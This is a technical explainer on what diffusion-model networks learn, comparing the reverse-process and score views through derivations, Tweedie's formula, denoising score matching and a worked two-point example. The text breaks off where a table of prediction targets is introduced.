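# What diffusion-model networks learn: the score at each noise level or the reverse denoising process

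## Adding noise to data and training a network to remove it

A diffusion model is a machine-learning system that generates new data by starting from random noise and using a neural network, trained on real examples, to remove the noise in steps. Diffusion models produce images, audio, video and protein structures, and examples include Stable Diffusion, Sora and AlphaFold 3 (Wang and Vastola, 2025, *The Hidden Linear Structure in Diffusion Models*). The idea dates from 2015, when Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed gradually destroying the structure in data and training a model to reverse the process. It caught on after *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) showed that it could produce high-quality images.

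Researchers describe the trained network in several ways. Some say it has learned the reverse of the noising process. Others say it has learned the score, the gradient of the log density of the noised data, which at every point points towards where noised data are denser. Others call it a denoiser, a function that estimates the clean data from noised data. Dieleman's *Perspectives on diffusion* gives more descriptions, including autoencoder and recurrent neural network.

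A reverse process is a family of probability distributions, a score is a vector field, and a denoiser is a function that returns one estimate for each input. An explanation of what the network learns has to begin with the training procedure, which is much the same whichever description a researcher prefers.

### The forward process

Let x be a clean sample, for instance a photograph written as a list of D pixel values. The forward process adds noise to it by a fixed rule that involves no learning:

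y = x + σε

Here ε is a list of D independent standard Gaussian numbers, also independent of x. The noise level σ is the standard deviation of the added noise, and y is the noised sample. When σ is small, y looks like the photograph with some grain, and when σ is far larger than the spread of the data, y is indistinguishable from pure noise. *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2022) varies σ from 0.002 to 80 for data with a standard deviation of 0.5.

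Papers usually describe the noise as added in many small steps (Ho and colleagues used 1,000), but a single draw can produce any given noise level. Independent Gaussian noises add up to Gaussian noise, and their variances add too, so a hundred steps of variance 0.01 have the same effect as one draw with σ = 1. The process of Ho and colleagues also shrinks the data a little at every step, which limits the overall size of the numbers. Dividing by the accumulated shrinkage gives y = x + σε again, with σ ending at about 157. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves that any schedule that mixes data and Gaussian noise in this way can be turned into any other by rescaling and changing the time variable, so the simple formula loses no generality.

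A single network handles all the noise levels. The correct output for the same y can vary greatly with how much noise y contains, so the network usually takes σ as a second input. Ho and colleagues use one set of weights for all 1,000 steps and supply the step number through the sinusoidal encoding that Transformers use for word positions. Dieleman notes that handling many noise levels is one of the differences from older denoising autoencoders, which usually handled only one.

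### The training loop

One pass of training goes as follows.

1. Draw a clean sample x from the training set.
2. Draw a noise level σ.
3. Draw the noise ε and form y = x + σε.
4. Feed y and σ to the network, and take its output as an estimate of x or of ε.
5. Compute the squared error of that estimate and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it.

If a network D(y, σ) estimates x, its loss is the average of ‖D(y, σ) − x‖² over all these random draws. The network can estimate ε instead, because subtracting σ times that estimate from y gives an estimate of x. An error in the estimate of ε becomes σ times as large in the estimate of x, so weighting squared errors in ε equally at all noise levels is equivalent to weighting squared errors in x by 1/σ². The distribution of σ in step 2 is also a design choice. Karras and colleagues draw the logarithm of σ from a Gaussian, with a median σ of 0.30,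 so that training concentrates on intermediate noise levels.

Each training pass uses individual noised samples, each at one noise level. Training never runs a reverse trajectory, a sequence of progressively cleaner samples in which each is computed from the one before, and the loss has no term for where such a sequence would end. Dieleman compares generation to running a recurrent network, which repeatedly applies the same operation to its own output. Engineers normally train recurrent networks by passing error signals back through many repetitions, but diffusion training passes them back through only one, which takes less compute. Because training covers only single steps, a claim about generated samples needs a separate argument that connects errors on single noised samples to the result of many steps in a row.

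### Why the best prediction is an average

No network can undo the noise with certainty, since many clean samples could have produced the same noisy sample y. But for each y, exactly one prediction minimizes the expected squared error.

Fix σ. Let u be whatever the network has to predict (x, ε or some mixture), let f(y) be any prediction rule, and let m(y) = E[u | y] be the conditional mean, the average of u over all the cases that give this y. Split the error as u − f(y) = [u − m(y)] + [m(y) − f(y)] and square it:

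E‖u − f(y)‖² = E‖u − m(y)‖² + E‖m(y) − f(y)‖² + 2E[(u − m(y)) · (m(y) − f(y))]

The last term is zero because, for a given y, m(y) − f(y) is constant and u − m(y) averages to zero by the definition of m. That leaves the squared distance between f and m, plus E‖u − m(y)‖². Training can shrink the distance, which is zero only when f equals the conditional mean. The other term measures how much u varies among cases with the same y. It does not involve f, so a larger network cannot reduce it.

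The fact is much older than diffusion models, and Guo, Shamai and Verdú treat it as well known in *Mutual Information and Minimum Mean-square Error in Gaussian Channels*. When u = x, the ideal network outputs the posterior mean E[x | y], the average of all clean samples that could have produced y, weighted by their probability given y. When u = ε, it outputs (y − E[x | y])/σ. Many recent models instead predict a velocity, a fixed combination of data and noise, for which the ideal output is also a combination of y and the posterior mean. Given y and the noise level, the ideal output for one target therefore determines the ideal output for the others. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026) uses this to carry theoretical results from one target to another.

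For a real network, the choice between predicting the clean data x and the noise ε can determine whether the model works. Ho and colleagues tried predicting x early on, but it produced worse images, so they settled on ε. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), noise targets always have about the same size, which keeps training numerically stable, but they fill every dimension of the space, so predicting them may take a larger network.

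Li and He (2025), in *Back to Basics*, compared predicting noise, velocity and clean data on two-dimensional data hidden in a higher-dimensional space, using a small network with layers 256 units wide. With 16 observed dimensions, the models that predicted noise or velocity already performed poorly. With 512, they failed completely, while clean prediction still produced reasonable samples. Kim (2026), in *Analyzing Learning-Dynamics Across Loss and Prediction Choices for Diffusion Models*, derives a bound that explains the failure. If the network first compresses its D inputs linearly to m numbers, it loses D − m directions of the noise, and the squared error of any noise prediction is at least D − m. The same compression can preserve data that occupy few dimensions. Many image networks have shortcut connections from input to output that avoid the bottleneck, which is probably why predicting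 noise worked well for years.

### A data set with two points

An example small enough to solve by hand helps here. Let x be a single number, +1 or −1 with equal chance. Given y, the probability of each value is proportional to the Gaussian density of the noise that it would require: exp(−(y − 1)²/2σ²) for +1 and exp(−(y + 1)²/2σ²) for −1. The ratio of these two expressions simplifies to exp(2y/σ²), so

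P(x = +1 | y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2y/σ²))

The posterior mean is the probability of +1 minus the probability of −1, which works out as

E[x | y] = tanh(y/σ²)

where tanh is the S-shaped function that rises from −1 to +1. Guo and colleagues give the same formula in the notation of signal processing.

When y = 0.5 and σ = 1, the probability that x = +1 is 0.73, and the posterior mean is tanh(0.5), about 0.46. The ideal denoiser outputs this mean, even though x is always +1 or −1, because the mean minimizes the expected squared error. That error is 0.79, compared with 1.08 for an output of +1, the more likely value of x. Similarly, the ideal noise prediction is 0.04, even though the true ε is either −0.5 or 1.5.

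The estimate depends on the noise level as well as on y. For the same y = 0.5, it is 0.06 at σ = 3, close to the overall mean of zero, and practically +1 at σ = 0.3.

The same pattern appears in images. Karras and colleagues computed the ideal denoiser for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and its output approached the average of the whole collection as the noise level rose. The tutorial *Step-by-Step Diffusion* (2024) warns that when papers describe a network as "predicting" the clean image, the ideal output is a blurry mix of images that would not pass for a real one. An average also carries less information than the distribution behind it. With only two possible values, a mean of 0.46 determines both probabilities, but with a third possible value at 0, many different sets of probabilities have that mean.

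### From averages to samples

To generate an image, the sampler, the procedure that calls the network repeatedly, draws pure Gaussian noise at the highest σ, obtains the network's estimate of x, moves part of the way towards it, and repeats this at lower and lower σ until the noise level reaches zero. At every level, the current y is meant to be distributed like real data with that much noise added. Ho and colleagues add a little fresh noise after nearly every move and call the network 1,000 times. Karras and colleagues also study a deterministic version, which needed only 35 calls per image. In its simplest form, it keeps the current estimate of x and shrinks the difference between y and that estimate in proportion to σ. With the ideal denoiser for the two-point data, y = 0.5 at σ = 1 becomes 0.48 at σ = 0.5. There the estimate is already 0.96, which moves y to 0.72 at σ = 0.25. The estimate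 is then 1.00 to many decimal places, and the last move ends at +1, a real data point, even though each estimate was an average of the two points. Raya and Ambrogioni (2023), in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models*, analysed the same data set with a sampler that adds fresh noise. They found that the choice between −1 and +1 depends almost entirely on the random movements around one critical noise level, which corresponds to a σ of about 1.19.

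### Three views of the same network

Ho and colleagues derive their loss from a variational bound, a limit on how improbable the model can make the training data. In their account, the network supplies the mean of each reverse transition, the probability distribution of a slightly less noisy sample given the present one. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) starts instead from the score, which equals (posterior mean − y)/σ². A theorem that Anderson published in 1982 gives the reverse process once the score is known at every noise level. Montanari (2023), in *Sampling, Diffusions, and Stochastic Localization*, connects diffusion models with stochastic localisation, a process in which noisy evidence about a hidden x accumulates until only one value remains possible. The network then represents the drift, the predictable part of the process's next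 small movement, and in the basic case the drift is a posterior mean.

With an ideal network, all three accounts depend on the same number, the posterior mean. In the two-point example, at y = 0.5 and σ = 1, the posterior mean is 0.46, which determines both the score, −0.04, and the average direction of the next reverse step.

The two accounts differ on what else the network has learned. A reverse transition depends on the size of the step and is close to Gaussian only when the step is small. In the example, a single jump from σ = 1 to σ = 0 would have to land on −1 or +1, so its distribution would not be Gaussian. The score and the posterior mean do not involve steps. Describing the process as a reversal also suggests that the network recovers the noise that the forward process added, whereas in stochastic localisation the process is driven by fresh random increments that cannot be predicted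 from its past.

People can also disagree about what a trained network has learned. A true score is a gradient, but training does not require the network's output to be the gradient of any function. The posterior mean may be taken over the training set or over the wider population it came from, and a sampler that follows the training-set average exactly can only reproduce training examples. The loss on single noised samples does not measure how errors build up over a whole trajectory, which matters to anyone who views the network as a reverse process.

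## The view that the network learns the reverse denoising process

The oldest description of a diffusion model treats it as a chain of probability distributions. *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues, 2015) defined the model as a sequence of reverse transitions that starts from pure noise. At each transition, the sampler draws a slightly less noisy sample from a distribution whose parameters, such as its mean and variance, come from the trained network. On this view, the network has learned to reverse the forward process by giving the correct probabilities for what a noisy photograph looked like one step earlier.

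A strong argument for this view is that a chain of transitions is a complete probability model, which assigns a probability density to every possible photograph. Researchers can therefore train it with the standard statistical method of making the training data as probable as possible, and can compare it with quite different models by how probable each makes the same data.

The reverse-process description also applies to data that has no score in the usual sense. Binary sequences, for example, have no log density to differentiate, but they still have reverse transitions. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues trained one model on binary sequences with a pulse in every fifth position. The forward process flipped bits at random until each was equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the network learned the flip probabilities for the reverse process. The generated sequences had the same regular pulse as the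 training data.

### From likelihood to a denoising loss

The loss from the previous section, a squared error on single noised samples, follows from this probability model in a few steps. Here p denotes the model's probabilities, q denotes those of the forward process, and Y is a trajectory of noised versions of x, from the least noisy to the noisiest.

The model's probability of x is a sum over every trajectory that could end at x, which is far too many to compute. But the forward process can easily produce trajectories that start from x. Averaging over those, and using the fact that the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, gives a lower bound:

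log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x, Y) − log q(Y | x)]

This is the variational bound. Training raises the right-hand side, which increases the probability of the data or narrows the gap between the two sides. The gap is zero when the model, given x, assigns every trajectory the same probability as the forward process does.

The bound splits into separate terms for the individual steps. Let y be the sample at noise level σ, and z the sample at the next lower level, s. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the forward step from z to y is

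q(y | z) = q(z | y, x) · q(y | x) / q(z | x)

Multiplying these over all the steps makes most of the fractions on the right cancel, since the numerator for one step is the denominator for the next. Each step then contributes one term to the loss:

E[KL(q(z | y, x) ‖ p(z | y))]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly one distribution approximates another and is zero only when they are equal. The other two terms cover the ends of the chain. One compares the noisiest samples with pure Gaussian noise and has no trainable parameters, and the other measures how well the last denoising step recovers the clean data.

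The target in this term is the reverse step given both y and x, although the network receives only y. Training uses this target because the reverse step given y alone depends on the entire data distribution and has no known formula, whereas the step given both is a simple Gaussian, and x is always available during training. Many different x could have produced the same y, and the single distribution p(z | y) that best fits all their targets is the mixture of those targets, weighted by the probability of each x given y. This mixture is the true reverse transition, so a model that could represent any distribution would minimize the loss by learning the reverse process exactly, which is the strongest argument for the view.

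The models of Ho and colleagues cannot represent any distribution, because they use Gaussians with a fixed variance. In the notation used here, the target has

mean = (s²/σ²) y + (1 − s²/σ²) x

variance = s²(σ² − s²)/σ²

The mean lies on the straight line from y to x. For a step from σ = 1 to s = 0.9, it is 0.81y + 0.19x. If the model's transition has mean μ(y) and fixed variance v, the divergence between the two Gaussians reduces to a squared distance between their means:

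E‖target mean − μ(y)‖² / 2v + constant

The network already has y as an input, so the only unknown part of the target mean is x. Suppose that μ uses the same formula with the network's estimate D(y, σ) in place of x. The parts that contain y cancel, which leaves

(1 − s²/σ²)² · E‖x − D(y, σ)‖² / 2v + constant

An error in x is σ times the corresponding error in ε. With ε̂ for the network's estimate of the noise, the same term is

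(σ² − s²)² / (2vσ²) · E‖ε − ε̂‖² + constant

This is the noise-prediction loss multiplied by a weight that depends on the step. *A Frequentist Statistical Introduction to Variational Inference, Autoencoders, and Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the noise predictor as a rescaled version of the network for the mean, so learning either one amounts to learning the other. Ho and colleagues found little difference between them when they trained on the bound with fixed variances. They measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better samples. On CIFAR-10, predicting the mean gave an FID of 13.22, and predicting the noise gave 13.51.

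### The weights that Ho and colleagues dropped

Ho and colleagues got much better images by training on a modified version of the variational bound. They removed the weight in front of the squared error, so that an error in ε counts equally at every noise level. This lowered the FID from 13.51 to 3.17.

With their noise schedule, and with v equal to the variance of the forward step, the bound's weight is about 0.27 at the second step of the forward process and about 0.01 at steps 100 and 1,000. Training on the bound therefore puts much of the emphasis on the first few steps, where the noise is almost invisible. Dropping the weights moves the emphasis to the harder problem of denoising very noisy images.

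The change made the likelihood slightly worse. The bound on the number of bits needed to store each colour value of a test image rose from 3.70 to 3.75. Ho and colleagues found that their models used most of these bits to describe details too fine for people to see, which explains how a model's likelihood can improve while its images get worse.

The loss weights make no difference for an ideal network, because the best noise predictor is the conditional mean of ε under either loss. *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2020) points out that if every noise level had its own parameters, each term could reach its minimum independently, whatever its weight. But a real network has limited capacity and shares its parameters across noise levels, so the weights determine at which noise levels it is most accurate.

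The best-known version of the diffusion model trains on a loss that its designers derived from the likelihood and then changed because the pictures looked better. This weakens the claim that a diffusion model is a likelihood model. However, the changed loss is still minimized by the same conditional mean at each noise level, so the change does not count against the claim that the network learns the means of the reverse transitions.

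### Fixed, learned and derived variances

Ho and colleagues also chose the variance v by hand. The variance of the true reverse transition, for each coordinate, is

s²(σ² − s²)/σ² + (1 − s²/σ²)² · Var(x | y)

The first part is the randomness that would remain even if x were known, and the second comes from not knowing x. Ho and colleagues tried two simple formulas for v, which gave similar results. One is correct if the data set is a single point, so that Var(x | y) is zero, and the other is correct if the data are standard Gaussian. When they trained on the full bound, having the network predict the variance along with the mean raised the FID from 13.22 to 23.69.

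Nichol and Dhariwal (2021), in *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, explained that the choice had mattered so little because the two formulas give almost the same number except in the last few steps of sampling, where the model fills in imperceptible details. In the notation used here, the first formula gives s²(σ² − s²)/σ², and the variance of the forward step, σ² − s², can serve as the upper value. Their ratio is s²/σ², so for a step from σ = 1 to s = 0.99 the two variances differ by only 2 per cent, which leaves very little for a network to learn. Adding more steps brings them closer.

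The likelihood is more sensitive, because those last few steps contribute most to the bound. Nichol and Dhariwal therefore had the network output, for each coordinate, a number that interpolates between the logarithms of the two variances. They trained the network on the unweighted noise loss plus 0.001 times the bound, and blocked the bound's gradient from changing the mean, so in effect the bound trained only the variance.

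On ImageNet pictures of 64 × 64 pixels, this lowered the negative log-likelihood from 3.68 to 3.62 bits per colour value and barely changed the FID (27.0 before, 28.0 after). Training everything on the bound lowered the negative log-likelihood further, to 3.57 bits, but doubled the FID to 56.7. On CIFAR-10, the full bound again gave the best likelihood and clearly the worst images. The learned variances were more helpful for sampling speed. With them, Nichol and Dhariwal could generate good images in as few as 50 network calls, while the model of Ho and colleagues needed hundreds.

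A good variance can be estimated without extra training. For an ideal noise predictor, the average squared length of ε, which is D, equals the average squared length of the prediction plus the average squared error. The average squared length of a trained network's outputs on noised data therefore gives an estimate of the remaining uncertainty, and hence of the average variance of each transition. Bao and colleagues published an analytic estimate of the optimal reverse variance, called Analytic-DPM, in 2022. De Bortoli, Galashov and colleagues review this and related methods in *Distributional Diffusion Models with Scoring Rules* (2025), and note that most keep only the diagonal of the covariance matrix, which ignores correlations between pixels.

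### When a step is too large

A transition with the correct variance can still have the wrong shape. In the two-point data set, with y = 0.5 at σ = 1, one jump to clean data must return only +1, with probability 0.73, or −1, with probability 0.27. This distribution has a mean of 0.46 and a standard deviation of 0.89.

Among all Gaussians, the one with that same mean and standard deviation gives the best value of the bound. But the only possible values are −1 and +1, and only about 10 per cent of this Gaussian's draws land within 0.1 of either. About 63 per cent fall between −0.9 and 0.9, in the gap between the two data points, and another 28 per cent fall below −1.1 or above 1.1. Training the network for longer would not help, because the Gaussian's mean and variance are already correct.

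A smaller step avoids the problem. The next sample comes from a Gaussian whose centre depends on whether x = +1 or x = −1. The true transition mixes the two Gaussians in the proportions 0.73 and 0.27, and its shape depends on the distance between their centres relative to the spread around each.

| Step from σ = 1 to | Centre if x = +1 | Centre if x = −1 | Spread around each centre | Shape of the transition |
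|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.39 | One hump, close to Gaussian |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | −0.63 | 0.43 | Two humps |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | Two separate points |

Images behave in the same way, except that a large step can lead to many more than two possibilities. Xiao, Kreis and Vahdat (2021), in *Tackling the Generative Learning Trilemma with Denoising Diffusion GANs*, identify two cases in which the reverse transition is Gaussian: when the step is very small, and when the noised data themselves have a Gaussian distribution. Photographs do not have a Gaussian distribution, so a sampler with Gaussian transitions has to take many small steps. Xiao and colleagues say this is why diffusion models are slow.

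### Networks that learn the whole transition

Several groups have tried to speed up sampling by training networks that represent the full transition, whatever its shape. All the models below give the network an extra random input, so the same y can produce different clean samples. In the two-point example, the network could output +1 for 73 per cent of the random inputs and −1 for the rest. These models need an objective other than squared error, because the best output under that loss is 0.46 for every random input.

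Xiao and colleagues used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator creates samples and a discriminator network learns to distinguish them from real ones. Their generator takes y, the step number and a random vector, and outputs a possible clean image. The sampler substitutes this image for x in the Gaussian formula for q(z | y, x) and draws the next sample z. The discriminator takes y and z together and estimates whether z could have come one step before y. The generator learns to produce pairs that the discriminator accepts.

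On CIFAR-10, this model reached an FID of 3.75 in four steps. Xiao and colleagues list the model of Ho and colleagues at 3.21 with 1,000 steps. Generating 100 images took the new model 0.21 seconds and the older one 80.5 seconds. Both models scored 0.57 on recall, a measure of diversity.

Their further tests suggest that the random input is essential. Without it, the four-step model's FID rose to 20.6 and its recall dropped to 0.42. Using several steps also helped. A one-step version, which amounts to an ordinary GAN, had an FID of 14.6 and a recall of 0.19. But eight steps gave slightly worse images than four. Xiao and colleagues suspect that more steps would require a larger network, since the model has to learn a separate conditional GAN for each.

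De Bortoli and colleagues avoid the discriminator. They train the network with a scoring rule, a formula from statistics that grades a predicted distribution against a single observed outcome. Let x̂ and x̂′ be the network's outputs for the same y and two independent random inputs. The loss is the average over all noise levels, with some weighting, of

E‖x − x̂‖^β − (λ/2) · E‖x̂ − x̂′‖^β

The first part of the loss rewards outputs close to the true clean sample, and the second rewards outputs that differ from each other. With β = 2 and λ = 0, the loss is the ordinary squared error. With λ = 1 and β between 0 and 2, it is smallest only when the outputs have exactly the distribution of x given y.

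In the two-point example with β = 1 and λ = 1, suppose the network outputs +1 with probability r and −1 otherwise. The loss at y = 0.5 is then 2(r − 0.73)² + 0.39, which is smallest at r = 0.73, the correct probability. A network that always outputs the posterior mean, 0.46, has a loss of 0.79, twice the minimum. Without the second part of the loss, the best network would always output +1, the more likely value.

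De Bortoli and colleagues tested the method on four image data sets. With few steps, the models with λ = 1 had better FID than ordinary diffusion models, by a factor of about three when the models received a label or attributes to guide generation and about 1.5 when they did not. The ordinary models used a sampler that adds fresh noise. The deterministic sampler of Karras and colleagues might have been a stronger baseline.

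As the number of steps increased, the order reversed. With around 100 steps, ordinary diffusion models were at least as good, and the models with λ = 1 fell behind. De Bortoli and colleagues suggest that the learned distributions are only approximate, so every step adds unwanted randomness, which accumulates over a long chain. Values of λ between 0 and 1 held up better, but they make the outputs less varied than they should be. For Gaussian data with β = 1 and λ = 0.5, the learned variance is only a seventh of the correct one. Robot-control experiments followed a similar pattern, in which some reward for variety helped with 2 or 16 steps, but leaving it out worked best with 50.

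*Transition Matching* (Shaul, Singer and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to large text-to-image models. It started from flow matching, a close relative of diffusion in which the forward process mixes data x and noise ε along a straight line and the network learns the average of x − ε given the current mixture. A basic flow-matching sampler moves a short distance in that average direction. *Transition Matching* instead trained the model to draw a random sample of x − ε from its distribution given the current mixture, and the sampler moved along that sample.

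Drawing a sample takes more computation than predicting an average, so the model divides the work between two networks. At each step, a network with 1.7 billion parameters processes the whole image once, and a small one with 40 million parameters then draws the sample by flow matching, starting from fresh noise and taking a few steps of its own. The small network's training loss is again a squared error, so it too learns an average. The model gets its complicated transitions by running the small network several times within each step of the large one.

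Shaul and colleagues trained their models and the flow-matching baseline on the same 350 million captioned images. The new model needed 16 passes through the large network, compared with the 128 that flow matching needed for its best quality. The time per image fell from 10.8 to 1.6 seconds. CLIPScore, which measures how well a picture matches its caption, rose from 26.0 to 26.8. PickScore, which estimates human preference, was nearly the same for both.

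Step size alone cannot explain the improvement. Shaul and colleagues also ran flow matching with 2,400 passes, where errors from step size should be tiny, and it scored almost the same as with 256. On ImageReward, another estimate of human preference, it scored 0.24, compared with 0.53 for the new model with 32 passes. Shaul and colleagues credit the richer transitions, but if the flow-matching network had learned the exact average, 2,400 steps should have been enough to sample the right distribution. The remaining difference probably comes from errors in the trained networks or from how each method strengthens the text prompt's influence during sampling.

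The new model is also limited, because within a step it draws each small patch of the image independently of the others, given the output of the large network. When Shaul and colleagues made the patches larger, so that more pixels were drawn together, quality improved for images generated in one to four steps but not for those generated in more.

### Why small steps need only the mean

The usual reply is that an ordinary network does not need to learn the shape of the transition if the steps are small. *Step-by-Step Diffusion* gives an elementary version of the argument. For a small step, the reverse transition is nearly Gaussian, and its variance is nearly that of the forward step, which is known in advance, so the network only has to learn the mean. The formula for the mean is exact for steps of any size, but the assumption that the distribution around the mean is Gaussian fails for large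 steps.

The tutorial shows that taking more, smaller steps reduces the total error, provided that the noised data have a smooth enough density. The divergence between the true transition and its Gaussian approximation shrinks with the square of the step's variance. Ten times as many steps make each error about a hundred times smaller, so the total is about ten times smaller.

The two-point data set has no smooth density at σ = 0, but the last steps cause little difficulty. When the noise level is small, almost every y that the sampler reaches is close to one of the two points, and the other is practically ruled out, so the transition has only one centre.

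The experiments mostly support this reply. De Bortoli and colleagues' models lost their advantage as the number of steps grew, and so did Shaul and colleagues' larger patches. Shaul and colleagues also prove that their random steps approach ordinary flow-matching steps as the steps become shorter. Many small random differences average out, so only their mean affects where the sample goes.

An ordinary diffusion network therefore learns only part of the reverse process, the mean at each noise level. The sampler supplies the step size, the variance and the Gaussian noise. Together, the network and sampler reverse the forward process if the mean is accurate and the steps are small. Starting from y = 0.5 at σ = 1, a long chain of these steps ends near +1 about 73 per cent of the time and near −1 the other 27 per cent. The network never outputs either probability, and its first estimate of x is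 0.46 in every run.

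## The view that the network learns the score at each noise level

According to the score view, the network learns the score, which is a vector field at each noise level. The mean of each reverse transition is a by-product of this simpler object. Dieleman's *Diffusion models are autoencoders* (2022) explains that the score is the gradient that gives the change to the data that makes it more probable, whereas the gradient used in training gives the change to the model's weights that makes the data more probable.

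### Fitting a density without its normalising constant

The score became a training target because statistical models often specify a density only up to a constant, p(y) = q(y)/Z, where Z is the integral of q over the whole space. In more than two dimensions, Z is usually impossible to compute. *Estimation of Non-Normalized Statistical Models by Score Matching* (Hyvärinen, 2005) proposed fitting the model by minimizing the expected squared distance between its score and the score of the data. This avoids Z because log p = log q − log Z and Z does not depend on y, so the score of p is the gradient of log q.

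The score of the data is unknown, but integration by parts removes it. In one dimension, let S be the model's score and p the data density. Expanding the square in ½E[(S − (log p)′)²] gives ½E[S²] − E[S · (log p)′] and a term that does not involve S. Because p · (log p)′ = p′, the middle term equals −∫S p′ dy. Integration by parts turns this into ∫S′ p dy, provided that S · p vanishes at infinity. The loss is then, up to a constant,

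E[S′(y) + ½S(y)²]

This loss is an average, over the data points, of a quantity computed using only the model. For a Gaussian model with variance v, centred on the mean of the data, the loss is −1/v + (data variance)/(2v²). It is smallest when v equals the data variance, which is also the maximum-likelihood estimate.

With D coordinates, S′ becomes a sum of D derivatives, one for each coordinate of the network's output. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*, considered this too much computation for deep networks and high-dimensional data such as images.

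### Why Song and Ermon added noise

Song and Ermon wanted to generate images from the score alone, and found that the score of clean images is a poor training target. If photographs occupy a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values, they have no density in that space and therefore no score. When Song and Ermon trained a network on clean CIFAR-10 images with a variant of Hyvärinen's loss that takes less computation, the loss fell at first and then fluctuated. The loss converged when they added noise with σ = 0.01, which is almost invisible on pixel values between 0 and 1.

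A second problem is that the training set has hardly any examples between clusters of data. Song and Ermon demonstrated this with a two-dimensional data set that had one fifth of its points around (−5, −5) and four fifths around (5, 5). The learned score was accurate only close to the two clusters.

Even the exact score was not enough for their sampler, Langevin dynamics, which repeats a small random move:

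y ← y + (α/2) · score + √α · fresh noise

With a small α and enough repetitions, the samples follow the density whose score is used. But on the two clusters, Langevin dynamics with the exact score put the wrong proportion of samples in each cluster. Multiplying the density of one cluster by a constant adds a constant to its log density, and the gradient removes that constant, which is also why Hyvärinen could ignore Z. The score inside a cluster therefore contains almost no information about the cluster's share of the data. The sampler can only get the proportions right by crossing the nearly empty region between the clusters, which takes a very long time.

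To solve this, Song and Ermon trained one network on many noise levels. At a high noise level the clusters overlap, so Langevin dynamics quickly reaches the right proportions. The sampler then moves to the next lower noise level, starting from the samples it already has. With ten noise levels from 10 down to 0.1, this recovered the correct proportions in the toy example.

For CIFAR-10, Song and Ermon used ten noise levels from σ = 1 to σ = 0.01, with 100 Langevin steps at each, and reached an FID of 25.32, close to the results of some GANs of the time. A model with only the lowest noise level did not generate reasonable images. The sampler used the score to sample from one noised distribution after another, with no reverse transition to undo a noising step.

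### Tweedie's formula

A formula from the 1950s connects the score of noised data with denoising. *A noise-corrected Langevin algorithm and sampling by half-denoising* (2024) traces it to a 1956 paper by Robbins, who credited the statistician Maurice Tweedie, and to an independent derivation by Miyasawa in 1961. *Physics Matters in PnP* (2026) says that Robbins also treated other kinds of noise, and that the formula links optimal denoising to the training objectives of diffusion models.

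Let p_σ be the density of y = x + σε. It is an average of Gaussian densities, one centred on each possible x:

p_σ(y) = E_x[N(y; x, σ²)]

Differentiating a Gaussian density with respect to y multiplies it by (x − y)/σ², so

∇p_σ(y) = E_x[N(y; x, σ²) · (x − y)/σ²]

Now divide both sides by p_σ(y). The left-hand side becomes the gradient of log p_σ. On the right, by Bayes' rule, dividing the Gaussian density by p_σ(y) weights each x by its probability given y. The result is Tweedie's formula:

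∇ log p_σ(y) = (E[x | y] − y)/σ²

The score therefore points from y toward the posterior mean. The derivation holds for any clean data, whether a smooth density, a thin surface or two points, because the added noise makes p_σ smooth. For the two-point data set, the score is (tanh(y/σ²) − y)/σ².

Differentiating again gives the uncertainty about x. Lai and colleagues derive the general version, which in one dimension is

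Var(x | y) = σ² + σ⁴ · (slope of the score at y)

At y = 0.5 and σ = 1, the slope of the score is −0.21, so the variance is 0.79, which is also the ideal denoiser's expected squared error there. Higher derivatives of the score give further details of the distribution of x given y. The denoiser's output of 0.46 gives only the mean of that distribution, but the way the output changes around that y determines the rest.

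In principle, the exact score at a single noise level determines the whole data distribution. Integrating the score gives log p_σ, the log density of the noisy data, up to a constant, which is fixed because probabilities add up to 1. Only one distribution of clean data produces a given p_σ. In practice, recovering the clean distribution from p_σ this way would greatly magnify small errors, which is why samplers lower the noise gradually.

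### Learning an unknown score from a known one

Tweedie's formula involves a posterior mean that nobody can compute for real photographs. In 2011, Pascal Vincent showed how to train on the score anyway. Once x is given, y has a Gaussian distribution centred on x, and the score of that Gaussian is

(x − y)/σ² = −ε/σ

The training program can compute this value because it sampled x and ε. Averaging it over every x that could have produced y gives the right-hand side of Tweedie's formula. *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching* (2026) derives the same relation from Fisher's identity, which states that the score of y is the average of the scores of y given x.

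Squared error is smallest at the conditional mean, so a network S(y, σ) trained on the known scores learns the unknown one:

E‖S(y, σ) − (x − y)/σ²‖² = E‖S(y, σ) − ∇ log p_σ(y)‖² + constant

This method is called denoising score matching. In the two-point example, at y = 0.5 and σ = 1, the target is +0.5 if x = +1 and −1.5 if x = −1. Given y, these targets have probabilities 0.73 and 0.27. Their average, −0.04, is the score at that point, although the network is never given that value as a target.

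Vincent's proof covered models whose output is the gradient of an energy function. *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution* (2012) extended the result to a much wider range of denoisers. Song and Ermon's network outputs its estimate of the score directly, without an energy function.

Hyvärinen's original loss also works on noised data. Lai and colleagues show that it is then equivalent to Stein's unbiased risk estimator, a formula that estimates a denoiser's squared error without the clean data. If x̂ is the denoiser's output, the estimate is

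‖x̂ − y‖² + 2σ² · (∂x̂₁/∂y₁ + … + ∂x̂_D/∂y_D) − Dσ²

Minimising the first term alone would produce a network that returns its input unchanged. For such a network, every derivative is 1 and the whole expression equals Dσ², which is the correct expected error. A denoiser, and therefore a score, can in principle be learned from noisy examples alone. Denoising score matching needs clean examples but avoids the derivatives, which take a lot of computation.

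### Converting between prediction targets

Tweedie's formula and y = x + σε connect all the common prediction targets. In the table, x̂, ε̂ and Ŝ are estimates of the clean data, the noise and the score. The last row is for flow matching, where v̂ is the network's estimate of x − ε, and y is the mixture of data and noise rescaled to the form x + σε.

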